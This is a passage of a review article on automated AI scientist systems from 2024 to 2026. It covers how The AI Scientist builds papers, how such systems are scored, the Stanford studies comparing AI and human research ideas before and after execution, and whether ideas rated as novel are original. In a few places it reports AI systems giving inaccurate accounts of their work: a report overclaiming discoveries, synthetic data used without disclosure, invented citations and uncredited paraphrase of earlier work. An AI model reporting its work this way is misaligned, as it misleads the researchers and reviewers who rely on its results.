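# Originality and persistence in automated AI scientist systems: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

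## What AI scientist systems do and how their work is judged

An AI scientist system is a program that carries a research project from the first idea to a written paper with little or no human help. It proposes a question, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for its experiments, and drafts a manuscript from the results. Current systems date from 2024 onwards and rely on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write both prose and working code.

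King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the ambition to build an AI scientist to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out molecular structures from chemical data, and to a laboratory robot called Adam. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to tell them apart and then revised the probability of each. King considers that last step part of what makes a machine a scientist, and does not think a language model qualifies just by writing a research paper. Under the looser definition, a program only has to get from idea to paper, which it can do without ever revising a hypothesis. A finished manuscript therefore does not show how much research went into it, whether the idea was original, or whether the program kept at a hard problem, dropped it or faked a solution.

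### Base models, scaffolds and agents

The base model is the trained language model that does the reasoning inside a system. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. The scaffold is the software around it, which supplies tools (a literature search, a program that runs code), memory and standing instructions, and runs the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns an action, such as a search query or a piece of code. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. Researchers call a base model running in such a loop an agent. Some systems run several agents with different instructions, such as one that writes code and another that criticises it.

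Scaffolds strongly affect results. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated*, an online overview of the field, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9 out of 100 in one scaffold and 73.3 in another on a test of 100 biomedical data-analysis tasks. The gap between Opus 4.7 and its predecessor was only 3.8 points. A weakness in an AI scientist system may therefore lie in the scaffold, and a better base model may not fix it.

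### One project from idea to paper

The AI Scientist is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and partners at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford. It works on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. The first version, from 2024, starts from code that a human has written, while the second, from 2025, writes its own. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both.

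The user names a subfield, and the program builds up an archive of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In the 2024 version, every new idea varies or extends ideas already in the archive, and the base model scores each one from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The program then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, in up to ten rounds of queries and discards any idea too similar to published work.

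An idea's rated novelty is the score a human or model reviewer gives it for how new it seems. An idea is original if it is new relative to published work, regardless of how reviewers rate it. The literature check is meant to test originality, but ten rounds of searching can miss an earlier paper.

The two versions differ most in their experiments. In the 2024 version, a human-written template reproduces a simple training run, such as teaching a small language model to imitate Shakespeare. The program plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using a coding assistant to alter the template. If the code crashes, the assistant receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment. Each run is limited to two hours. The program keeps notes on the results in a journal, which it consults in later steps and when writing the paper.

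The 2025 version replaces this fixed sequence with a tree search. Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, made up of a plan, a script, the results and any errors. The program grows the tree by picking several nodes at once and producing a modified copy of each. With a preset probability, it picks a node whose code failed and tries to repair it. Otherwise it tries to improve a working node, starting with the one a language model rates most promising based on the measurements and plots (a method called best-first search). Unlike in a fixed sequence, a failed attempt ends only its own branch, and the program can go back to any of the others.

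The search has four stages. The program gets a basic prototype running, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes or varies components one at a time to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next, and the program abandons the rest. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a run about shortcuts, the superficial cues that a model may learn in place of the real pattern. In the first node, the program built a set of handwritten digits in which colour gave a misleading clue, and tested whether slowing down part of the learning made a model less reliant on it. In later nodes, it fixed a training crash and added two more image collections, and in the last stage it varied details such as the length of the warm-up period.

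This tree branches over ways of carrying out an idea that the program has already chosen, so the program can use it to backtrack only among experiments. The third and fourth stages stop only when the computing budget runs out. How long The AI Scientist keeps at a problem is therefore largely a setting that its designers chose, and is weak evidence of whether the base model is persistent or gives up easily.

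The program writes the paper by filling in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and it searches Semantic Scholar again for work to cite. In the 2025 version, a model that can read images checks the figures against their captions. That version typically takes between several hours and a little over fifteen hours to complete the whole process.

The last step is the Automated Reviewer, a separate program built on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five reviews of the finished paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and merges them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading conference. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing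 scores about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66%, in an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences.

The Automated Reviewer and the human committees had matching totals but made opposite errors. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. It rejected only 17% of those the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for the committees. This leniency is a particular problem in a tool meant for screening machine-written papers. Lu and colleagues also used it to compare base models, and found that papers scored higher with newer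 models and with more experiments per project. The trend may well be real, since the same reviewer scored every paper, but it only shows how one language model rated papers written by other language models.

### The workshop test

To have humans judge the work, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers from the 2025 version to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. This one covered the limits of deep learning, including failed ideas for improving it. The organisers agreed to the test in advance, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

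One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI reports that the paper outscored 55% of the human-written submissions. It presented a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. The organisers said that in all likelihood they would have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper. The other two papers did not reach the acceptance threshold.

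The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted, so the program's one acceptance out of three is a modest result. The three papers were also not a random sample of the program's output, because the researchers filtered it by hand at every stage. They chose the final papers for their fit with the theme, for code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and for correct formatting, though nobody altered the ideas, code or text. Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering the program would have produced the same three papers among others, at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to pick out those three. *XScientist* (2026), which presents a different research system, warns against reading the outcome as an unbiased one-in-three success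 rate.

The team's own reviewers judged that one of the papers met the standard of a workshop and that none met the standard of the main conference. Lu and colleagues list the common faults:

- naive or underdeveloped ideas
- incorrect implementations of the main idea, and other errors in the experiments
- a lack of deep methodological rigour
- figures that appear both in the main text and again in the appendix
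- hallucinations (confident falsehoods), such as inaccurate citations

They add that it is unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas comparable to the great conceptual leaps in science. The newest base models in their study date from mid-2025, so some of the coding errors may already be less common.

In other fields, AI scientist systems have struggled even to finish a project. *Can AI Conduct Autonomous Scientific Research?* (Agrawal, Anadkat, Athimoolam and colleagues, bioRxiv preprint, January 2026) tested eight open-source AI frameworks on two practical drug design tasks. According to Scripps AI Enablement, none completed a full research cycle. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) also reports that none of the eight succeeded.

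Gulluoglu and colleagues then ran newer systems on three problems of their own. One was to identify from public data which patients with inflammatory diseases fail to respond to treatment. Kosmos, a system that alternates between data analysis and literature search, worked on it for about eight hours and returned a polished report claiming several major discoveries, but it had missed important datasets and treated two nearly identical ones as independent. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5, named sensible datasets but never tried to download them. On another problem, predicting the properties of drug-like molecules from a few hundred measurements, Kosmos matched the human expert, which was the only autonomous success in the study. The AI Scientist regularly completes its projects, but it works in a field where the data are easy to download and every experiment can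 be run as code.

### Three ways of judging the work

**Automatic scoring.** A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check or score. MLE-bench, for example, collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for predictive-modeling contests, and a program compares each agent's entry with the scores that won medals for human competitors. Such tests are objective, inexpensive and easy to repeat, and agents have done well on them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2026 results in which agents beat human experts, including one from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

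These scores depend partly on how many attempts are counted. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, note that OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, reached medal level on MLE-bench in 16.9% of single attempts, and that its chance of at least one medal rose to 34.1% with eight attempts. Human scores can also combine several attempts. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the figure for 32 hours of human work is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Whether code runs is also a poor sign of whether it is correct. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks drawn from science, one system's programs ran without error 92.2% of the time but gave the right result 32.4% of the time.

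The larger limit on scoring is that much research has no measure of success that a program can compute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a system for writing scientific software that found improvements wherever there was such a measure. Kirgis and colleagues give examples of work that lacks one, such as choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and it is time to start over. A good score also doesn't imply a new idea. On MLRC-Bench, where agents devise methods for research competitions, Zhang and colleagues report almost no correlation (−0.06) between a method's rated novelty and how well it worked.

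**Blind peer review.** Human reviewers can assess work that no program can score, and when they do not know who wrote a paper, they hold machines and people to the same standard. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. This is a more impressive result than the workshop paper, although humans helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

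Acceptance means that a few reviewers, with a few hours each, found a paper good enough. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments and does not expect them to verify every line. Reviewers also see only what the manuscript contains, and *The more you automate, the less you see* found that some AI scientist systems used synthetic data without disclosing it in their papers.

Acceptance also depends a good deal on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same set of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent if the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. Out of 100 papers, each committee would accept 25, including about 12 that the other rejected, so they would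 disagree on about a quarter of the papers. The 50% rejection figure does not apply directly to a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. A second committee there would probably accept most of the same papers, but only because it would accept most submissions anyway.

Luck matters more when a developer can easily make many attempts. If each generated paper had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88% chance of at least one success, and could announce only that one. Lu and colleagues disclosed all three of their submissions and used no other venue, though they had selected the papers before submitting them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports every attempt. Of four projects meant to run from idea to paper, three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-written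 research. Although the numbers are small, that account tells readers more about reliability than an acceptance alone.

**Grading by subject experts.** Specialists can examine the work in much more depth than conference reviewers have time for. Scientists who checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports found that the evidence supported 79.4% of them, but a report can consist mostly of true statements and still miss the point. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which describes a system that ran three psychology studies with human participants, instead used structured expert review of whole manuscripts, arguing that no objective test of a manuscript's quality exists. In biology and chemistry, a system's hypotheses can also be tested in the laboratory, and Scripps AI Enablement ranks experimental confirmation above every other kind of evidence.

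Kirgis and colleagues extend expert grading with what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings or have been trained on them. The graders have spent months on the same question, so they can tell whether the agent made progress on it or produced something that only resembles a paper. They rejected both of the papers that agents produced in the first two trials.

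The method can produce biased grades, because the graders know that a machine wrote the paper and may favour the approach they took themselves. Each case also needs a willing team with unpublished work and days to devote to the review, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Two cases can show in detail how an agent went wrong, but not how often agents go wrong across machine learning, let alone across science.

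## Ratings of AI research ideas before and after they are carried out

A team at Stanford University compared many AI-generated research ideas with many human ones in two stages, using judges who did not know which were which. In 2024 it had experts rate written proposals, and in 2025 it reported what happened when other researchers carried some of them out. All the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The studies are still useful because they appear to be the only experiment in which experts reviewed the same human and AI ideas both before and after someone carried them out.

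### Rating the written proposals

For the first stage, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote an idea, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both but never reviewed their own.

All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing its instructions, without retraining it. Prompting projects need little computing power, and the team already planned to have people carry the ideas out. The seven topics were bias, coding, safety, multilingual use, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. The human writers chose their topics, and the team then generated an AI idea on each one, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting topics.

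The human writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas got another $1,000.

The AI ideas came from a fairly simple program built around Claude. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers from Semantic Scholar and wrote 4,000 short seed ideas. Each request to the model included ten of the papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The team measured how similar the ideas were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier one. Despite the instruction, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch and the running total levelled off, so a longer run would have added few. The 5% figure depends on the 0.8 threshold, which the team chose by inspecting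 pairs of ideas.

Claude then ranked the surviving proposals in a five-round tournament, judging two at a time and giving the better one a point. When the team tested this ranker on pairs of real conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time.

Reviewers saw 49 ideas from each of three conditions:

- human ideas
- AI ideas, taken from the top of the program's own ranking
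- AI ideas with human reranking, which the first author picked by hand from the program's output (17 of the 49 were also in the AI condition)

Because human and machine prose can be easy to tell apart, the team standardised the proposals. Each followed one template, with a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in a uniform style, and the first author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ideas.

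The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea, and spent about half an hour on each. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. Feasibility means how practicable an idea is to carry out with the time and means available. Averaged by idea, the scores were:

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas, human reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
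| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a lead that large. It remained significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The two Stanford professors on the team had expected to find no difference.

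Human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, but the difference was well within the range of chance, and the study was too small to show whether a real difference exists. Later papers often report the difference as a finding. *HindSight* (2026) and *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) both cite the study as showing that AI ideas are more novel but less feasible, whereas Zhang and colleagues correctly note that the feasibility difference was not significant.

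### What a novelty rating leaves out

Reviewers' ratings of novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore earn a high overall score even if reviewers doubted it was feasible.

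In their written comments, the reviewers complained that the AI ideas were vague about implementation, used datasets that did not suit the question, and rested on unrealistic assumptions, such as a model being able to flag most of its own false statements. One AI proposal involved further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, which requires many specialised processors. The reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing work and easier to carry out, but often incremental.

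Nor does a high novelty rating establish originality, since a reviewer may simply not know the paper that got there first.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was higher for the NeurIPS committees (66%) and for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024 (71.9%), but those reviewers were judging finished papers. This disagreement makes the score of any single idea unreliable. It does not explain why AI ideas scored higher as a group, because the reviewers did not know which ideas came from AI, so their errors should have affected AI and human ideas equally.

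Language models were no better at judging the ideas. The best one agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, and the reviewer program from the first version of The AI Scientist agreed 43.3% of the time.

The human ideas in the comparison were also typical ones for the people who wrote them. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. Researchers with an outstanding idea had good reason to keep it for themselves. The program, by contrast, submitted the ideas it ranked highest from a pool of thousands. The study therefore shows that reviewers found the selected output of a 2024 model more novel than the ordinary ideas of NLP researchers. That is still surprising, but it is a narrower result than the headline claim.

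### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the prompting methods proposed in 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, would work. They registered their hypotheses and design in advance.

Each of the 43 researchers chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning where the idea came from. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent about 100 hours on average. The study team paid them $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and covered the computing costs. 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

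Because these ideas already had scores from the first study, the team could calculate an ideation-execution gap for each, which is the change in its review score between the written proposal and the finished project. Take novelty. The AI ideas had averaged 5.778 as proposals and averaged 4.729 as finished projects, a fall of 1.049. The human ideas went from 4.912 to 4.903, which is practically no change. The AI ideas therefore lost about 1.04 points relative to the human ones. The other scores moved the same way:

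| Score | Human, before → after | Change | AI, before → after | Change | Relative loss for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 1.35 |

Effectiveness is the most informative of these, because the first score was a forecast and the second was based on actual results. On average, the forecast was right for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas.

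The overall score also fell for human ideas, perhaps because reviewers hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a plan. The last column subtracts the human change, which removes any such effect that applied equally to both groups.

Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means a paper is acceptable but not good enough for a major AI conference, and a 3 means a clear rejection. Some projects scored higher, and several participants later developed theirs into papers. The averages also give little information about the best ideas, which may matter most to a research group that can generate hundreds of ideas and test them cheaply.

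### Whether the AI ideas finished behind

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four measures, by 0.17 for novelty and roughly 0.6 for each of the others. The statistical significance of this lead depends on what counts as a data point.

Counting each review separately gives 85 data points for human ideas and 96 for AI ideas. Human ideas then score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, overall score and soundness (5.38 against 4.73), which measures how well the experiments were designed and done. The difference in novelty is not significant. Averaging the reviews of each idea leaves 19 data points for human ideas and 24 for AI ideas, and no difference is significant.

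The two counts disagree because reviews of the same project are not independent. Four or five people read the same paper, and if the method in it failed, most of them will mark it down. Averaged over reviews, human ideas led by 0.59 on the overall score. If all 181 reviews were independent, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that lead) would be roughly 0.23, so the lead would be well over twice what chance usually produces. If the reviewers of each project had agreed perfectly, the reviews would amount to only 43 independent observations. The standard error would then be about 0.47, and a lead of 0.59 could easily be due to chance. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

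Another difference is that the test on reviews checked only whether AI ideas scored lower, while the test on ideas allowed for a difference in either direction. Allowing for both directions doubles the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none). Halving the smallest p-value from the test on ideas, 0.175, to match the test on reviews still gives about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

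A claim about AI ideas in general should be tested by counting ideas rather than reviews, because we would learn very little about other projects from twenty reviews of one bad project. Si and colleagues accept this and say that they lack the statistical power to confirm their hypothesis of a difference in the final scores.

The fall in the AI scores is significant even when each idea counts once, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. The team explains this by saying that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas. I doubt that this is the main reason, because the comparison removes this variation only if ideas that scored well as proposals also tended to score well as projects, and they did not. For AI ideas, the correlation between the two scores was −0.02 for novelty, 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, it was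 never above 0.21.

A simpler reason is that the gap is large, because it adds the lead that AI ideas had before execution to their deficit afterwards. For excitement, the lead was 1.25 and the deficit 0.59, which makes a gap of 1.84, so about two thirds of the gap is the lost lead. The experiment gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but it does not settle whether they ended up worse than the human ones.

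### What the reviewers could see only afterwards

Many reviewers of the original proposals had assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could judge the actual results. For instance, they gave an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks a low overall score because it did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy.

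Reviewers of the finished projects also commented on the experiments, which few reviewers had discussed at the proposal stage. They noticed that one project used different metrics from earlier work on the same problem, and that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives although well-known benchmarks existed. They called a third very expensive to run. All three were AI ideas. Most of these weaknesses would have been hard to spot in a plan, though a careful reader could have caught some of them.

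The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since testing an idea does not change how much it differs from earlier work. The review form may partly explain it, because it also asked whether the idea "brings fresh insights", and a method that fails may offer fewer of them. Reviewers may also have let general disappointment affect every score. Changes in the novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in the overall score, but at only 0.43 with changes in the effectiveness score.

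The people carrying out the ideas could change experimental details, such as the datasets, models or metrics, but not the proposed method. They had to list every change, and the team checked the lists. They made an average of 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas. The team stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method.

Some changes fixed plain mistakes. One AI proposal relied on a nonexistent set of ethical dilemmas, which the participant dropped. Other changes added comparison methods that the proposal had left out. Such fixes probably raised the AI ideas' scores, because a program working alone might have gone ahead with the flawed plan.

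The ban on changing the method may have had the opposite effect. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) reconstructed the history of eight research projects and argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the researchers started with. In each project, a particular result or paper led them to change one part of the idea. Participants in the execution study could not make such a change after a poor first result. The final scores therefore measure the ideas as written, rather than what a good researcher might eventually have made of them. The rule applied equally to human and AI ideas, but one group may have had more to gain from revision.

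### Other explanations for the fall

Regression to the mean could explain part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores. Every review score depends partly on luck. If the 24 AI ideas that people carried out had happened to draw generous reviewers, their scores would have dropped the second time regardless of quality. The published averages allow a rough check. As proposals, these 24 ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, 0.52 above the 5.48 average for all 49 ideas in the AI condition. The 19 human ideas that were carried out started 0.27 below their group's average. If both sets had merely returned to their group averages, the AI ideas would have lost 0.79 relative to the human ideas, but they lost 1.83.

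By the same calculation, luck in the first round could explain 0.11 of the 1.04 points lost on novelty, 0.63 of 1.84 on excitement and 0.65 of 1.35 on the overall score, or about a tenth, a third and almost half. This assumes that the scores fell all the way back to the group average, which is reasonable given how weakly the first scores predicted the second. It also uses the lower of the two AI group averages, and the average for the reranked ideas would give smaller figures. A substantial fall remains on every measure.

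The AI ideas seem to have been given slightly stronger researchers, which can happen by chance when only 43 people are randomly assigned. They had a median of 11 papers and 118 citations, against 5 and 36 for those working on human ideas, and rated themselves more familiar with their topics. They spent less time on the work, an average of 93.7 hours against 112.6, which could mean that they made less effort or that the AI ideas were quicker to test or failed sooner. Reviewers gave the code the same average score in both groups (3.58 out of 5) and judged the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless work is unlikely to explain most of the fall in the AI ideas' ratings.

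The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 did not finish, all but one for what the team describes as personal reasons. Some may have lost interest in a poor idea. If so, results from the finished projects would overstate the quality of whichever side had more poor ideas.

The uniform style hid who had written a proposal, but a well-presented plan can still sound better than it is. The AI proposals were about 30% longer, and the extra detail may have made them more convincing. Selection may have added to this, because Claude chose the top AI ideas by reading text alone. If it overrates impressive-sounding plans, as human readers do, it would have ranked those plans highest. Nobody filtered the human ideas this way. At the second stage people wrote all the papers, which would have removed any advantage the AI proposals had from their presentation.

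Li and Chen found something similar with a language model as the judge. For each of 26 early research ideas, they paired the next version that the authors had carried out, described without its results, with an untested rewrite by a language model. Reading only the text, the judge rated the rewrite better overall in 10 pairs and the authors' version better in 13, and its ratings of the rest were inconsistent. It favoured the rewrites on feasibility, 16 to 8, although with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. It clearly favoured the authors' versions on novelty, 19 to 3. The rewrites were again longer. The feasibility ratings suggest that text alone can make an untested plan look feasible, but human experts may not make the same mistakes as a model judge.

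The wording of the proposals seems to me a plausible cause of much of the fall in ratings, though the study cannot separate its effect from that of the quality of the ideas. The gap would be real in either case, because a reader choosing among the proposals would still have been misled.

Some AI ideas were less feasible than they looked. The clearest evidence comes from six AI proposals that called for human evaluation, typically by recruiting experts or native speakers to judge a model's answers. The participants replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. No human idea needed that change. One of the six, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, had excited its first reviewers largely because of the planned study with native speakers. A language model did the judging instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper listed the missing human evaluation as a weakness.

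Reviewers had given these proposals credit for work that was not going to happen. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the average fall in scores for AI ideas became slightly larger (for effectiveness, 1.92 instead of 1.88). AI ideas also needed a new dataset or metric more often than human ideas did, so impractical plans may have lowered the scores of some other projects. Such plans cannot explain the whole fall, and much of the rest probably happened simply because many of the methods did not work as well as reviewers had hoped.

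### Evidence from newer models

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* appeared at ICLR in 2026, but its research ideas date from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models, though later research covers parts of it.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest study. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were proposals by six language models, and half were based on papers that human researchers published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the human-based documents on presentation (58 against 62), 12 points lower on feasibility and 20 points lower on expected success (50 against 71).

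This is the reverse of the 2024 result, in which reviewers expected AI ideas to work at least as well as human ones. The comparison has changed too much to conclude that newer models have worse ideas. The human side now consists of published papers, whose ideas had already held up when carried out, rather than ideas that researchers thought up for a study. The blinding was also weaker. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were machine-written, compared with 39% of the human documents, and this suspicion may have lowered the proposals' scores. Most of the six models are also small or inexpensive. The best-rated, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but below them on feasibility and expected success. Since nobody carried out the AI proposals, expected success is again only a forecast.

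Other recent studies use programs to carry out AI ideas. Si and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found the results misleading, because their program often skipped or altered steps of the method. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had newer models propose ways to improve two standard training tasks and then implement them. When GPT-5 implemented the ideas, 42% to 78% ran to completion, depending on the task and the model that proposed them. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, beat the starting solution on both tasks.

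On one of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet could carry out 84% of its own ideas, but GPT-5 completed only 42% of the same ideas. Feasibility evidently depends on which model carries out the idea as well as on the idea itself. The study does not compare AI ideas with human ones, and its measure, the best of 50 attempts, is far more favourable than the averages in the Stanford studies.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a before-and-after design. It compared ideas selected by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ideas from the paper's own selection method, which looks for workable combinations of concepts that existing researchers are unlikely to try. Human experts gave the new method's ideas about the same average rating as those of the best competitor. An automated system then investigated the ideas and wrote reports, and the new method's reports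 did better in a blind comparison. So here too, the ratings of the proposals did not predict the ranking of the finished work. However, the test was small and included no ideas written by people.

In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* compared AI-generated and human papers separately on the quality of their ideas and of their execution. The AI papers were worse on both, by 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Language models did the scoring, and the Stanford results give reason to distrust them as judges of ideas, so the scores may not show that weak ideas are the larger problem. There are now far larger surveys of human opinion, including *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), for which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses, but these too cover only ideas that had not been carried out.

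It may be possible to predict results better than the reviewers in these studies did. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A model trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results was right 77% of the time on published work, and on NLP ideas it beat human experts by a wide margin. On unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, its accuracy was 63.6%. At that accuracy, the model could help a lab decide which of several hundred ideas to try first, though it would still be wrong about more than a third of the pairs.

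## Whether ideas rated as novel are new to the literature

The reviewers who gave AI ideas higher novelty scores in the 2024 Stanford study were comparing each idea with the papers they happened to know. An idea can be new in other ways too:

- It is new to its reviewer if the reviewer has not come across it before.
- It is new to the system if it appears neither in the program's own records nor in the text that its base model learned from.
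- It is new to the literature if nobody has published it. Only this makes it original.

An idea can be rated as novel when it is only a known method under a new name. Self-consistency, a prompting technique from 2022, has a language model answer the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. A program could now propose "Jury Prompting", in which independent jurors, each a run of the same model on the same question, reach verdicts and the majority decides. A reviewer who has never read about self-consistency might well give this a high novelty score. But a programmer would write the same code from either description, so the idea is not new to the literature. It is probably not new to the system either, because the base model's training data likely included the 2022 technique, even if the program's archive contains nothing like it.

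The duplicate filter in the Stanford study compared the program's ideas only with one another, so it could show that an idea was new to that run but not that it was new to the literature.

### Searching for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for similarity to existing work, instead of scoring how new they seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased earlier work, with a method that matched the source's part by part, or borrowed significantly from it. Those 12 documents did not credit the work they drew on.

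A reviewer scoring novelty can move on if no similar paper comes to mind, whereas these experts had to search for one. The same idea could therefore get a good novelty score in one study and count as copied in the other. Being told to find similarities may also have made the experts quicker to see a match, which would make the figure too high. But they may have missed some sources, which would make it too low. With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, even if the sample was representative.

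The documents got past the automatic plagiarism detectors built into the systems that wrote them. Gupta and Pruthi then had a language model plagiarise ideas on purpose, so that they knew the right answer, and found the detectors inadequate in these controlled experiments too.

### How the systems check novelty

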